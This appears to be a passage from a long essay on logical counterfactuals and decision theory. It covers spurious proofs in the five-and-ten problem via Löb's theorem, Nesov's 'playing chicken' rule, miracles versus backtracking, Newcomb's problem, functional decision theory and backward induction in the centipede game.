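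Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof, but an actual agent has to stop searching at some point. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it and applies it to a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most k steps, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program faces a copy of itself, both find the proof and cooperate if k is large enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already used Löb's theorem to design programs that cooperate in this way. A proof that makes its own conclusion true can therefore lead to a good result, as it did for these programs, or to a bad one, as it did for the agent with the two bills, depending on which statement each was trying to prove.

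Ordinary models of knowledge have trouble with the theorem too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the assumptions that cause the trouble. The agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows every theorem, it knows what it knows, and it can form sentences about its own knowledge. The first two are logical omniscience again. Most logics of knowledge add that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent can then prove "if I know p, p is true" for any p, so by Löb's theorem it can prove any p, including 1 = 2. The paper shows that the same problem arises in S5, the logic of Ada's decision tree, if we read "necessarily" as "the agent knows", and in the usual logics of belief. It proposes two weaker systems that avoid the contradiction.

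### Doubt, experiment and playing chicken

Demski and Garrabrant think a little uncertainty often fails to solve the agent's problem. Even an agent that knows its code can't be sure that its hardware will work, but if it is 95% sure it faces the choice between the bills, it can go through the same argument within that 95%. Uncertainty also leads the agent to imagine the wrong thing. Suppose it almost always takes the path on the left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it asks what would happen if it went right, it imagines going right with damaged circuits, which would be bad for many reasons. An agent that always went left for this reason would be making a mistake, even though it assigns a nonzero probability to going right.

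The agent could instead experiment by taking each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This gives it real evidence about the $10, but an act may have different results as an experiment than as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her code. If she steals only as a rare, random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not care, so she learns that stealing pays, even though nobody would hire her if she stole as a matter of policy.

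Slepnev's agent was safe because it collected all the theorems it could find and used the one with the largest payoff. This requires somebody to choose a limit on proof length, and in a complicated world the proof of the genuine theorem about the $10 may exceed that limit. Without a limit, the agent would never finish collecting theorems. It could instead stop at the first theorem it finds for each act, but that theorem may be spurious. Searching short proofs first avoids this when the payoffs are easy to derive from the code. But spurious proofs hardly get longer as the world gets harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find them first.

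Vladimir Nesov suggested a stranger remedy. Before the agent looks at any payoffs, it checks for each act whether there is a proof that it won't perform that act. If it finds one, it performs the act immediately. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. It works as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent won't take the $10. By the rule, it then takes the $10, so the proof has a false conclusion. If the system proves only truths, there is no such proof.
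2. Suppose there is a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0". The code of the world also gives a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10". Together they prove that the agent won't take the $10. By line 1 this is impossible, so there is no proof of the first claim.
3. The agent is left with the genuine theorems and takes the $10.

The agent never has to carry out its threat, which only ensures that there is no proof about its own choice for it to find. To check for such a proof with certainty, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given claim has a proof. Turing's theorem implies that no computer can do this for every claim.

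Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asks whether an agent could manage without the rule. The agent in this model tests possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it starts with $5 for the smaller bill and $0 for the larger one. If there is a proof that it won't take the $10, there is also a proof that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, so it would keep the $0 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it does take the $5. The argument requires the agent to know the order of its own search, since otherwise it can't tell which provable payoff it will keep. If it starts instead with $10 for the larger bill, it takes the $10.

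Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best available result in every world of this type. For each act, the agent must first test a payoff at least as high as any it could receive. For example, it might try to prove that taking the $5 would bring it infinite wealth. It can prove this only by proving that it won't take the $5, so it is in effect playing chicken. This strongly supports Nesov's rule, but only for agents that know everything provable and keep the first payoff they find.

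Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before choosing that bill, so a brain scan reveals its choice without any proof. We could extend the rule to evidence of this kind, but then the agent would sometimes have to carry out its threat. Strong evidence that an agent won't jump off a cliff is easy to get, and an agent that responded by jumping would be worse off than one that took the $5.

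A further example suggests that finding the right proofs would not be enough to solve the problem. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds to Garrabrant's idea that a supposition's genuine consequences are the ones with short proofs. In its example, act 2 always yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 would yield 10. Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 would presumably yield 10. Yet there is a short proof that if the agent performs act 1, it gets 0.

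The proof starts from the supposition that the agent performs act 1 and gets something other than 0. Arithmetic must then be consistent, because the agent would otherwise have got 0. The agent's search must also have succeeded, because the agent performs act 1 only if its search succeeds. Together, these imply that the supposition is consistent with arithmetic. So arithmetic together with the supposition proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. The supposition is therefore false, and the agent performs act 2.

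The post attributes the trouble to the second fact, which involves reasoning backwards from the act to the search that caused it. In Pearl's causal models, an intervention prevents this by cutting the act off from its causes, but there is no generally accepted way to make such a cut in a web of logical implications. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to develop one, using propositions in place of variables and inferences in place of arrows. It runs into difficulty because an inference may need several premises and a proposition may follow from many different sets of premises.

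For the two bills, the obvious method is to replace the call to agent() in the code of world() with "$5", run the program, and then do the same with "$10". This treats the agent as a black box, and it always gives the right answer here. Slepnev admitted in the comments that his method adds little to this one unless the world also contains something like agent2(), a different program that provably gives the same output. If we replace only the call to agent(), agent2() still gives the old output. Benson-Tilsen gives the same reason for studying proofs. The aim is an agent that can recognise copies of itself by reasoning, as theories such as functional decision theory require, and to do that it has to consider its own code.

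Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. Another comment on Slepnev's post describes a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that act 1 would pay 1 and equally confident that act 2 would pay 5. It performs act 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are then true, the first because the agent doesn't perform act 1. No reward for accuracy, however large, would give the agent a reason to change its mind.

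### Suppositions the agent has not refuted

All these agents have trouble with counterpossibles. One simple proposal is that an agent may reason from an impossible supposition until it has ruled the supposition out. This "epistemic criterion" depends on what the agent explicitly knows, not on what follows from that knowledge. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* similarly argues that these counterfactuals make sense only for bounded reasoners who lack the resources to settle the supposition.

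Imagine someone who has to set out 8,051 chairs and doesn't know whether the number is prime. She can suppose that it is, and infer that the chairs won't form a complete rectangle unless she puts them all in one row. She can also suppose that it isn't, and infer that some rectangle with more than one row will work. She doesn't infer that 2 + 2 = 5 from either supposition, because she knows of no contradiction in either. When she discovers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she gives up the first supposition and everything she inferred from it, and keeps the rest of what she knows.

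This is a good description of how people work on problems they haven't solved, and it fits a planner that compares its acts before it knows which one it will select. It lets Ada use ten columns for the digit of π without requiring nine impossible worlds to exist. But Bjerring's argument limits how it can be stated. If the agent explicitly knows the easy consequences of everything it explicitly knows, it knows all the consequences, and no false supposition meets the criterion. The criterion therefore has to refer to the steps the agent has actually carried out, which may depend on accidents such as which factor it tried first.

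The criterion also doesn't prevent the agent from taking the $5. When the agent finds its proof of P, it may not yet have taken the extra step of concluding that it won't take the $10. The supposition "I take the $10" then passes the test, and the agent has a valid proof that it leads to $0, even though that conclusion is spurious.

We can't work out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently just from what she hasn't ruled out. Suppose Ada guesses heads and the coin lands tails. If we hold fixed how the coin landed, she would have been right had she guessed tails. If we instead hold fixed that her guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads. We know enough about coins to reject the second answer. But there is no established account of which mathematical facts depend on which, and learning which combinations of facts Ada hasn't ruled out doesn't help.

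The most serious difficulty with the epistemic criterion is that an agent loses suppositions as it reasons, and a better reasoner loses them sooner. Even reasoning about a supposition can rule it out. The person with the chairs may refute "8,051 is prime" while working out what would follow from it. Under the criterion, an agent that knows which bill it will take can no longer ask what the other would have brought, so it could not regret a choice or learn from it. The engineer who knows the chess program's code could not say that it would have retreated the bishop if the retreat had scored 0.7, although she is right to say so. Mathematicians also reason from suppositions they know to be false, as Rosen's example about inconsistent arithmetic shows. The criterion may identify when an agent can use a supposition without special precautions, but it is too strict as an account of which counterfactuals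 make sense.

A second proposal explains these cases better. It holds that someone who asks what would happen if a program did something its code rules out is asking about a low-resolution model of the program, in which "the program retreats the bishop" is one possible value of a variable. The model leaves out the code, so it contains no contradiction. It is a small world in Savage's sense. The engineer can use it before she reads the code and keep using it afterwards, just as the cook can keep using her table after she hears the weather forecast.

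*Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* similarly suggests that agents should model themselves as if they were somebody else. People already do this when they set an alarm clock based on a rough idea of how sleepy they will be. An agent with such a model can work out the consequences of each of its choices the same way it does for other people, whose code it has never seen.

On the second proposal, an agent that learns more doesn't have to lose its options. Demski and Garrabrant note that people have no difficulty with the two bills. Someone who knows she will take the $10 can still see that the $5 would leave her with less. If she also thinks about herself, she may predict something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this does no harm because she still takes the $10. She can know what she will choose, but she needs a model in which the payoff depends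 on which bill she takes and not on why she takes it.

The proposal is weak because it doesn't specify which details a person should leave out of her model. The cook may ignore the election because it makes no difference to the omelette. By the same standard, a person choosing between two bills may ignore the workings of her brain, since each bill is worth the same however she comes to pick it up. But the applicant for the security job can't ignore her code, because the interviewer reads it and her chance of being hired depends on what it contains. A model that leaves out the code gives her the wrong answer about stealing, and a model that includes all of it again implies that only one act is possible.

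## What to hold fixed when an act is supposed otherwise

Anyone who imagines a different act has to imagine something else different too. If Ada orders tea in a deterministic world, a world where she orders coffee must differ from it in its past or its laws. The chess program is even more constrained. If we keep its code and the position the same, it could retreat the bishop only if a fact of mathematics were different.

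The physical facts alone don't seem to determine which facts to change when we suppose that someone acted differently. That is an argument for conventionalism about alternatives, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened until people settle, by habit or agreement, what to hold fixed. Yet decision theorists argue about what to hold fixed as if there were a right answer, and in some of their examples a lot of money depends on it.

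### A broken law or a different past

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* presents the problem as four claims that each look true but can't all be true. Suppose the laws are deterministic, nothing ever violates them, and Ada orders tea.

1. If she had not ordered tea, nothing would have violated the laws.
2. If she had not ordered tea, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
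3. If she had not ordered tea, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been so, then anything they jointly entail would have been so too.

The initial conditions and the laws entail every truth about history. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that every such truth would still have been true if Ada had not ordered tea, which contradicts the third. Someone who gives up the third claim has to say that nothing depends on what Ada orders, and it would then be hard to see why anyone should think about alternatives.

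David Lewis gave up the first claim. On his account, the closest worlds where Ada orders coffee match ours until shortly before she orders. Then a small "miracle" occurs, such as the firing of a few extra neurons, and from then on everything follows our laws. As McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the event is a miracle only under our laws, because the other world has slightly different laws that permit it.

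Cian Dorr gives up the second claim instead. On his view, the closest worlds obey our laws without exception and have the same visible history as ours, but they differ microscopically all the way back to the beginning. Philosophers call this backtracking. Dorr's view resembles List's café example, where the history in which Ada orders coffee has the same agent-level past but a different microstate.

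Dorr's account has the awkward consequence that if Ada had ordered coffee, the early universe would have been different. He argues that Lewis's account has an equally strange one. In his example, Frank has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic, and he is debating Nancy, who thinks it has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

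Lewis used the small miracle to answer van Inwagen's consequence argument, which needs the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), he distinguished two abilities. The stronger is the ability to do something that would itself violate a law or cause a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light. Nobody has that ability. The weaker is the ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law *would have been* broken. Ada needs only the weaker ability to order coffee, because the violation would come just before her order, which would neither be the violation nor cause it. If "having a choice about the laws" means having the stronger ability, van Inwagen's premise is true, but it doesn't follow that Ada has no choice about coffee; if it means having the weaker one, Lewis rejects the premise.

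A backtracker can likewise say that Ada could do something such that the past would have been different if she did it, even though she has no influence over the past. These replies show that a compatibilist need not credit people with absurd powers, but they don't show that Ada could have ordered coffee, since an incompatibilist will deny that she has even the weaker ability.

### Newcomb's problem

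Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. Kment works through a version in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* in which you are 99% confident that she was right, whichever choice you make.

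Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by your credence in it given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory, in its best-known form, uses your credence that the outcome *would* follow if you performed the act. The predictor filled the box yesterday, and nothing you do now will change its contents. Let p be your credence that the million is there:

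- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is. Supporters add that if you could see into the opaque box, you would take both whatever you saw, so you may as well take both now.

A causal theorist needs counterfactuals because her decision depends on how things would differ if she acted otherwise, not only on what her act would cause. Kment shows this with an example of two buttons. If you press yours, the world will improve tomorrow. If you don't, Mary will certainly press hers, with the same result. Your pressing would cause the improvement, but if you care only about the improvement, you have no reason to press, because it will happen anyway.

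The dispute between Lewis and Dorr makes no difference here, because both hold the contents of the box fixed as part of the visible past. The evidential theorist in effect holds the predictor's reliability fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice. A medical example counts against doing this in general. Suppose smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so by the evidential calculation, it can be better to give up a pleasure that has no effect on the disease.

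Causal theorists can also explain why people sometimes hold later events fixed. Kment imagines that you turn down lottery ticket 17 and that 17 then wins a draw governed by chance. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, even though the draw came after your decision. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might well have lost, because the choice of machine influences the draw and your purchase doesn't. This suggests that, in general, we should hold fixed whatever the supposed event doesn't influence. In a deterministic world, however, Ada influences neither the past nor the laws, and if we hold both fixed, she can't order coffee.

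### Bets on the past and the laws

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, used this difficulty to construct counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the first, L is the claim that certain deterministic regularities are the laws of nature. Ada is almost certain that L is true, and she must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Obviously she should bet on L.

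On Lewis's account, though, suppose that L is true and she bets on it and wins. If she had bet against L, a small miracle would have made L false, so she would have won that bet too. Since betting against L would win whenever betting on it would, she is at least as confident that betting against L would win as that betting on it would. The causal theory therefore allows her to bet against a claim she is almost certain of.

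Ahmed's second example concerns a claim H about the state of the world in the distant past. Ada knows that if L is true, H determines that she takes bet A, and the falsehood of H determines that she takes bet B. In McNamara's version, the payoffs are these:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bet B | wins $10 | loses $1 |

If we hold the past fixed, bet B is $9 better in each column. But if L is true, Ada can only end up in the top left or the bottom right. She will win $1 if she takes A and lose $1 if she takes B. She is almost certain of this when she chooses, so taking B seems absurd.

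Switching to Dorr's account helps with both of these bets but not with a variant that Gallow describes. Ada is certain what the initial conditions of the universe were. One bet pays $10 if she is right about them and nothing otherwise. The other pays $1 if she is right and $11 otherwise. She should take the first. But according to a backtracker, if she had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been different. If she takes the first bet and gets $10, she would have got $11 from the second. If she takes the second and gets $1, she would have got nothing from the first. So the second bet comes out $1 better whichever she takes.

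Some causal theorists accept the strange verdicts. Adam Elga points out that the argument for bet B has the same form as the argument for taking two boxes, since in both cases one act is better whatever the facts outside the agent's influence are. James Joyce replies that the examples are not genuine decisions, and Dorr thinks they are too outlandish for our judgements about them to be reliable. Dorr's reply has some force, but Ahmed's first bet is hard to dismiss as outlandish because it needs only a physicist who is asked whether she believes her own theory.

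### Keeping the causal theory, or part of it

Gallow keeps both the laws and the past fixed by giving up the fourth of his claims. He uses causal models, in which an intervention sets the act and leaves alone whatever the act doesn't influence. One model includes Ada's act and whether a miracle occurs, and changing her act there doesn't produce a miracle. Another includes her act and the initial conditions, and changing her act there doesn't change those conditions. Gallow doesn't allow a model that includes all three, because variables in a causal model must be able to take any combination of values, and "no miracle" and "the same initial conditions" together rule out a different act. The restriction has a separate justification, since without it we could conclude that playing poker causes people to play cards.

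On Gallow's account, no law would have been violated and the initial conditions would have been the same, but there is no answer to whether *both* would have held. He also doubts that the two together are outside our control just because each is. He cites McKay and Johnson's example of an untossed coin that nobody could have made land heads or made land tails, but that somebody could have made land one way or the other by tossing it. Gallow's account gives the right result for the variant about initial conditions and for a similar bet on miracles. Ahmed's own bet on H is harder, because Ada doesn't know whether H is true. If H is simply a fact about the past that she doesn't influence, holding it fixed makes bet B $9 better again.

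The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* raises eleven objections to Gallow's account. One is that it should be rational to accept a bet that the laws are unviolated, a bet that the initial conditions were as they were, and a single bet on both. Gallow endorses accepting the first two but finds it unclear what to do about the third.

A more damaging objection fits everything into one model by describing the laws loosely. Suppose the laws contain a constant that might be 0 or 1 and is actually 1, and the model records only that the laws have this general form. With the constant at 1, Ada turns down a bet that some past disaster never happened. With the constant at 0 and the same initial conditions, the disaster never happens and she takes the bet. The initial conditions and the general form of the laws are compatible with either act, so the model may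 hold them fixed while her act varies. It then implies that if she had taken the bet, the disaster would never have happened. Gallow therefore needs a further rule about which variables a model may contain.

McNamara thinks the problem is Lewis's fixed standard of similarity. Two people see Fred step back from the edge of a roof. One says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. The other says Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Neither seems wrong, because they hold different things fixed. Lewis knew about such cases, but McNamara thinks even counterfactuals about what an act would bring about depend on context.

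On McNamara's account, each context makes some question salient, and we hold its answer fixed when we suppose a different act. Every possible answer must be compatible with every option, and the act must not influence which answer is true. In Ahmed's first bet, the question is whether L is true, so Ada should bet on L. In Newcomb's problem, it is how much money the opaque box contains, so she should take both boxes. In Ahmed's second bet, the table leads us to ask whether H is true, but we could as easily ask whether L is. If we held both answers fixed, Ada would have only one option. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed and counts every world that Ada thinks possible. Her credence that an outcome would follow an act then equals her credence in the outcome given the act, as in the evidential theory. The expected results are about $1 for bet A and −$1 for bet B.

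This agrees with what most causal theorists want to say, but the decision to hold neither answer fixed looks tailored to the example. A defender of one-boxing might ask for similar treatment in Newcomb's problem by asking whether the predictor is accurate. McNamara answers that the chooser does influence the predictor's accuracy, since she can make yesterday's prediction wrong. The context may supply the questions, but causal facts limit which of them the chooser can use.

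Kment abandons more of the causal theory. He holds fixed every fact that the decision doesn't influence, including the laws and the past, and calls it "a form of wishful thinking" to consider worlds where those facts are different. Since some acts may be impossible given those facts, he assesses each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If L is true and bet A is compatible with the past, H must be true and Ada wins $1. If L is true and bet B is compatible with the past, H must be false and she loses $1.

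As a result, the right way to decide depends on what an agent believes about determinism. If she is certain that facts outside her influence determine her act, Kment's rule matches the evidential theory. If she is certain that they don't, it matches the causal theory. Otherwise, the value of an act A is a weighted average:

U(A) = w × EV(A) + (1 − w) × CV(A)

Here EV(A) is the evidential value of A assuming such facts determine her act, CV(A) is its causal value assuming they do not, and w is her credence that they do, given that A is compatible with them.

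In Newcomb's problem, the evidential part favours one box by $979,000, while the causal part favours two by only $1,000. If w is the same for both acts and the predictor is 99% reliable when the act is determined, one box comes out ahead once w exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. On Kment's theory, then, anyone who even slightly suspects that determinism is true should take one box. Kment accepts that the theory conflicts with the dominance principle behind two-boxing and defends a restricted version of that principle. Many causal theorists will find it hard to believe that such a small doubt should reverse the decision, when everyone agrees that the choice has no effect on what is in the box.

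### Supposing a different output

An agent who follows functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, asks what would happen if the procedure that produces her decision gave one output or another. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek prefers causal decision theory but grants functional decision theory's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks whether its suppositions make sense.

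In Newcomb's problem, both the choice and the forecast depend on the agent's procedure. If the procedure's output were "one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and supplied the million, so the agent should take one box. In the smoking example, the agent's procedure does not affect whether she was born with the lesion, so she may smoke. The theory therefore agrees with the evidential theory about the boxes and with the causal theory about the lesion.

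Functional decision theory has a stranger result if both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million dollars, and causal and evidential decision theory both imply that she should take both boxes. Functional decision theory implies that she should still leave the $1,000, because if her decision procedure took both boxes in this situation, the predictor would probably have left the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this conclusion, but critics, including Schwarz, think it counts against the theory.

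The theory also seems to need counterpossibles. If a mathematical function gives the output "one box" for an input, it could not have given "two boxes" for that input. The theory's inventors admit that they can't satisfactorily explain how to reason from such suppositions. Kocurek replies that the problem often doesn't arise, because the phrase "my decision procedure" is ambiguous. It may name one particular function, whose output could not have been different. Or it may mean whichever procedure the agent has, and that could have been a different one, just as the winner of a race could have been somebody else. The machine on the table could have been running different code and would then have retreated the bishop, with no change in mathematics.

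Kocurek argues that people need only the second reading, since hardly anyone knows which function describes how they decide. On that reading, however, functional decision theory involves supposing a different past, in which the agent had a different procedure when the predictor examined her. People facing Newcomb's problem are then left with the old question of whether to hold past facts fixed. Functional decision theory lets only those that depend on the procedure vary.

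The first reading matters to an agent that is certain which function it runs and certain that it would still run that function if the output were different. Such certainty may be reasonable for an artificial agent with access to its source code. Schwarz objected that impossible suppositions could break the rules of probability. On the supposition that A is both true and false, A and not-A should each have probability 1, yet the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent's word "not" may change its meaning under an impossible supposition, but the theorist's "not" keeps its ordinary meaning, so the theorist's probabilities still obey the rules.

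Kocurek then treats impossible suppositions in general as changes in meaning. The agent looks for interpretations of its symbols that make "my function returns two boxes" true, and checks what else they make true. This makes sense of the supposition without an impossible world. But there are very many interpretations, and the agent needs to know which are reasonable. Otherwise, in the five-and-ten problem, it might choose one on which the larger bill is worth nothing.

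### Whether the choice is a convention

Everyone in these disputes chooses what to hold fixed, and they often choose differently. A conventionalist has to show more than this, because we can have good reasons for a choice. Driving on the left is a convention in the full sense because the British could have agreed to drive on the right and it would have worked just as well.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, uses an electrical circuit to show how a causal model depends on what somebody controls. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance. Suppose that 2 amps flow through a 5-ohm resistor at 10 volts, and we ask what would happen if the resistance were 10 ohms. If the power supply holds the voltage at 10 volts, the current falls to 1 amp. If it holds the current at 2 amps, the voltage rises to 20 volts. The causal arrow runs from voltage to current in the first circuit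 and from current to voltage in the second, although the same equation holds in both.

We choose which supply to install, but once it is in place, we can't choose what happens when someone changes the resistor. An engineer who expected a constant-current supply to hold the voltage at 10 volts could measure it and find that she was wrong. So the answer depends on our choice of supply, but it isn't arbitrary.

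Decisions can also show that we held the wrong things fixed. Fred's friend may be right that Fred would have jumped only with a net below him, but that gives Fred no reason to jump without one. A physicist who keeps betting against well-tested laws will lose money, no matter how she and her colleagues have agreed to use the word "would".

Newcomb's problem is less like the circuit, because the two sides agree about what causes what. Even a causal theorist would make herself a one-boxer before the prediction if she could, since this would cause the million to be there. But she decides after the prediction, and the two sides disagree about whether to judge her decision by its effects from then on or by the results of having a procedure that makes such decisions. Their dispute therefore doesn't depend only on whether she controls a single act or a whole procedure.

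Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory, argues that settling such disputes by appealing to usefulness is circular. We choose one way of constructing counterfactuals over another because it is more useful, meaning that we would do better with it, and this claim is itself a counterfactual.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000, so taking one box looks more useful if we compare the two groups. A causal theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed and replies that every one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. Each side argues in a circle, measuring usefulness in a way that favours its own counterfactuals, so watching more people choose would not settle the dispute.

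The circle looks harmless in the other cases. One could reply to Leong that we can often judge a method by what actually happens when people use it, as we do with the voltmeter and the physicist's losses. He could answer that this still assumes we would get similar results in future, which is true, but anyone who learns from experience assumes the same, so it is no special objection to counterfactuals.

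Another possible reply is that nobody has to justify counterfactuals from scratch. People grow up imagining alternatives, and they can use this habit to find and correct its own mistakes. This would be viciously circular if using the habit could never reveal a mistake in it. Ahmed's examples show that it can, because he used ordinary judgements about which bet to take against an account that Lewis had built on ordinary judgements about what would have happened. An evolutionary explanation would give the habit less support. Our ancestors may have survived because they imagined alternatives well, but they never had to deal with a reliable predictor, so habits that worked for them could fail in Newcomb's problem.

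Even in Newcomb's problem, the disagreement isn't about a convention. If everyone agreed to call two-boxing rational, one-boxers would still leave with more money, and two-boxers would still say the predictor had given them less to choose from.

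## Moves in a game that no one will make

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts before the chooser. In most games the opponent has yet to reply, so to judge a move, a player has to work out how her opponent would answer it. If she then rejects the move, that answer never comes. Game theorists therefore solve games by using claims about moves that, according to the solution, nobody will make.

The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ada and Bob take turns, and at each turn the player can stop the game or continue. The game theorist Robert Aumann discusses a family of such games in *On the Centipede Game* (1998). The version with three turns can go in four ways:

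| Play | Ada's first turn | Bob's turn | Ada's last turn | Ada gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stops | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | continues | stops | – | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | continues | continues | stops | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | continues | continues | continues | 3 | 6 |

To solve the game by backward induction, we start at the end. At her last turn, Ada would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop. Bob can foresee this, so he expects 4 from stopping and 3 from continuing, and he would stop too. Ada can foresee that, so she expects 2 from stopping at once and 1 from continuing. She therefore stops, although play 3 would have been better for both of them.

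Ada stops because of what Bob would do at a turn he never gets, and he would stop there because of what she would do at a turn she never gets. Game theorists include such turns in a strategy, which is a plan for every turn a player might have. Ada's strategy is "stop, and if you get another turn, stop again", and following the first half ensures that the second half never applies. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) points out that the unused part of a strategy could be interpreted as a plan the player made before the game, what she would do in the most similar world where she gets the turn, or what the other players think she would do.

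### What Bob would make of a surprise

Backward induction seems to rely on common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on. But if this implies that Ada stops at once, and she continues instead, Bob would learn that one of his assumptions was false. He might decide that she continued by accident, or that she doesn't reason as he thought and will continue again.

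Suppose Bob would give probability q to Ada's continuing at her last turn. Continuing is then worth 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q to him, and stopping is worth 4, so he should continue if q is more than ⅓. Ada can work this out. If she plans to stop at her last turn and gives probability p to his continuing, then continuing now is worth (1 − p) + 4p = 1 + 3p to her. Stopping at once is worth 2, so she should continue if p is more than ⅓. Whether she should stop therefore depends on how Bob would explain a move that a rational Ada supposedly never makes.

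The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987. He later wrote in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that most of the field had come to accept one of his claims, that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after somebody had departed from them. But Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, nobody departs from those strategies. He used a demanding notion called substantive rationality, which requires that a player would act rationally at every turn she might have, including turns she knows she won't get. If this is common knowledge, Bob knows that Ada would stop at her last turn, so he would stop before then. Ada knows this, so she stops at once.

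Robert Stalnaker, whose work on counterfactuals came up earlier, reached the opposite result, that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. It may be true that Ada would stop if she somehow found herself at her last turn, and Bob may know this. But that does not settle what Bob would believe about her if he learned that he had been wrong about her first move. In a passage that Bonanno (2018) quotes in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, Stalnaker complains that Aumann's definition has "a strong and implausible belief revision policy" built into it.

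Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that the two results are consistent by giving a formal model in which both are true. It traces the difference to how each author reads "if the player were to reach this point, she would be rational there". In the three-turn game, suppose that Ada continues. If we hold fixed Bob's belief that she will act rationally later, he stops and she gets 1. If we let him draw his own conclusion from her surprising move, he may continue, in which case she gets 4. Logic alone doesn't favour either reading, but that doesn't leave us free to choose between them, because whether Bob would still trust Ada to act rationally is a fact about him.

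Aumann then found a way to do without the disputed "would" in this game. Aumann assumes only that, at the start, it is common knowledge that players choose rationally at the turns they actually get. A choice counts as rational if the player doesn't know of another that would bring her more. For three turns, the argument amounts to this:

1. Play 4 is incompatible with the assumption, because Ada would continue at her last turn for 3 when she could stop for 4.
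2. Both players know this. Play 3 is therefore incompatible too, because Bob would continue knowing that he will get 3, when he could stop for 4.
3. Both know this as well. In play 2, Ada would continue knowing that she will get 1, when she could stop for 2.
4. Only play 1 is left.

The argument contains no claim about what a surprised Bob would do. Aumann notes that the weaker assumption isn't always enough in games where players can see all earlier moves. The result also depends on judging Bob by what he knows when his turn comes. Aumann shows that if we judge him by what he knew before the game started, play 3 becomes possible.

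Even in the centipede game, the argument shows only that common knowledge of rationality rules out every play except stopping at once. Suppose Ada knows that Bob would continue if she surprised him by continuing. If she stops, she gets 2 when she knows she could have had 4, so stopping is irrational too, and the players' rationality can't be common knowledge. Whether two players can satisfy Aumann's assumption therefore still depends on what Ada thinks Bob would do at a turn he won't get. Samet (1993) reports that theorists disagreed even about whether common knowledge of rationality is possible in games like this.

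### Making every move possible

Reinhard Selten proposed a way around the puzzle in 1975. Suppose that at every turn a player has some small probability ε of making a move she didn't intend, and that these slips are independent of one another. We keep only the strategies that remain best as ε approaches zero.

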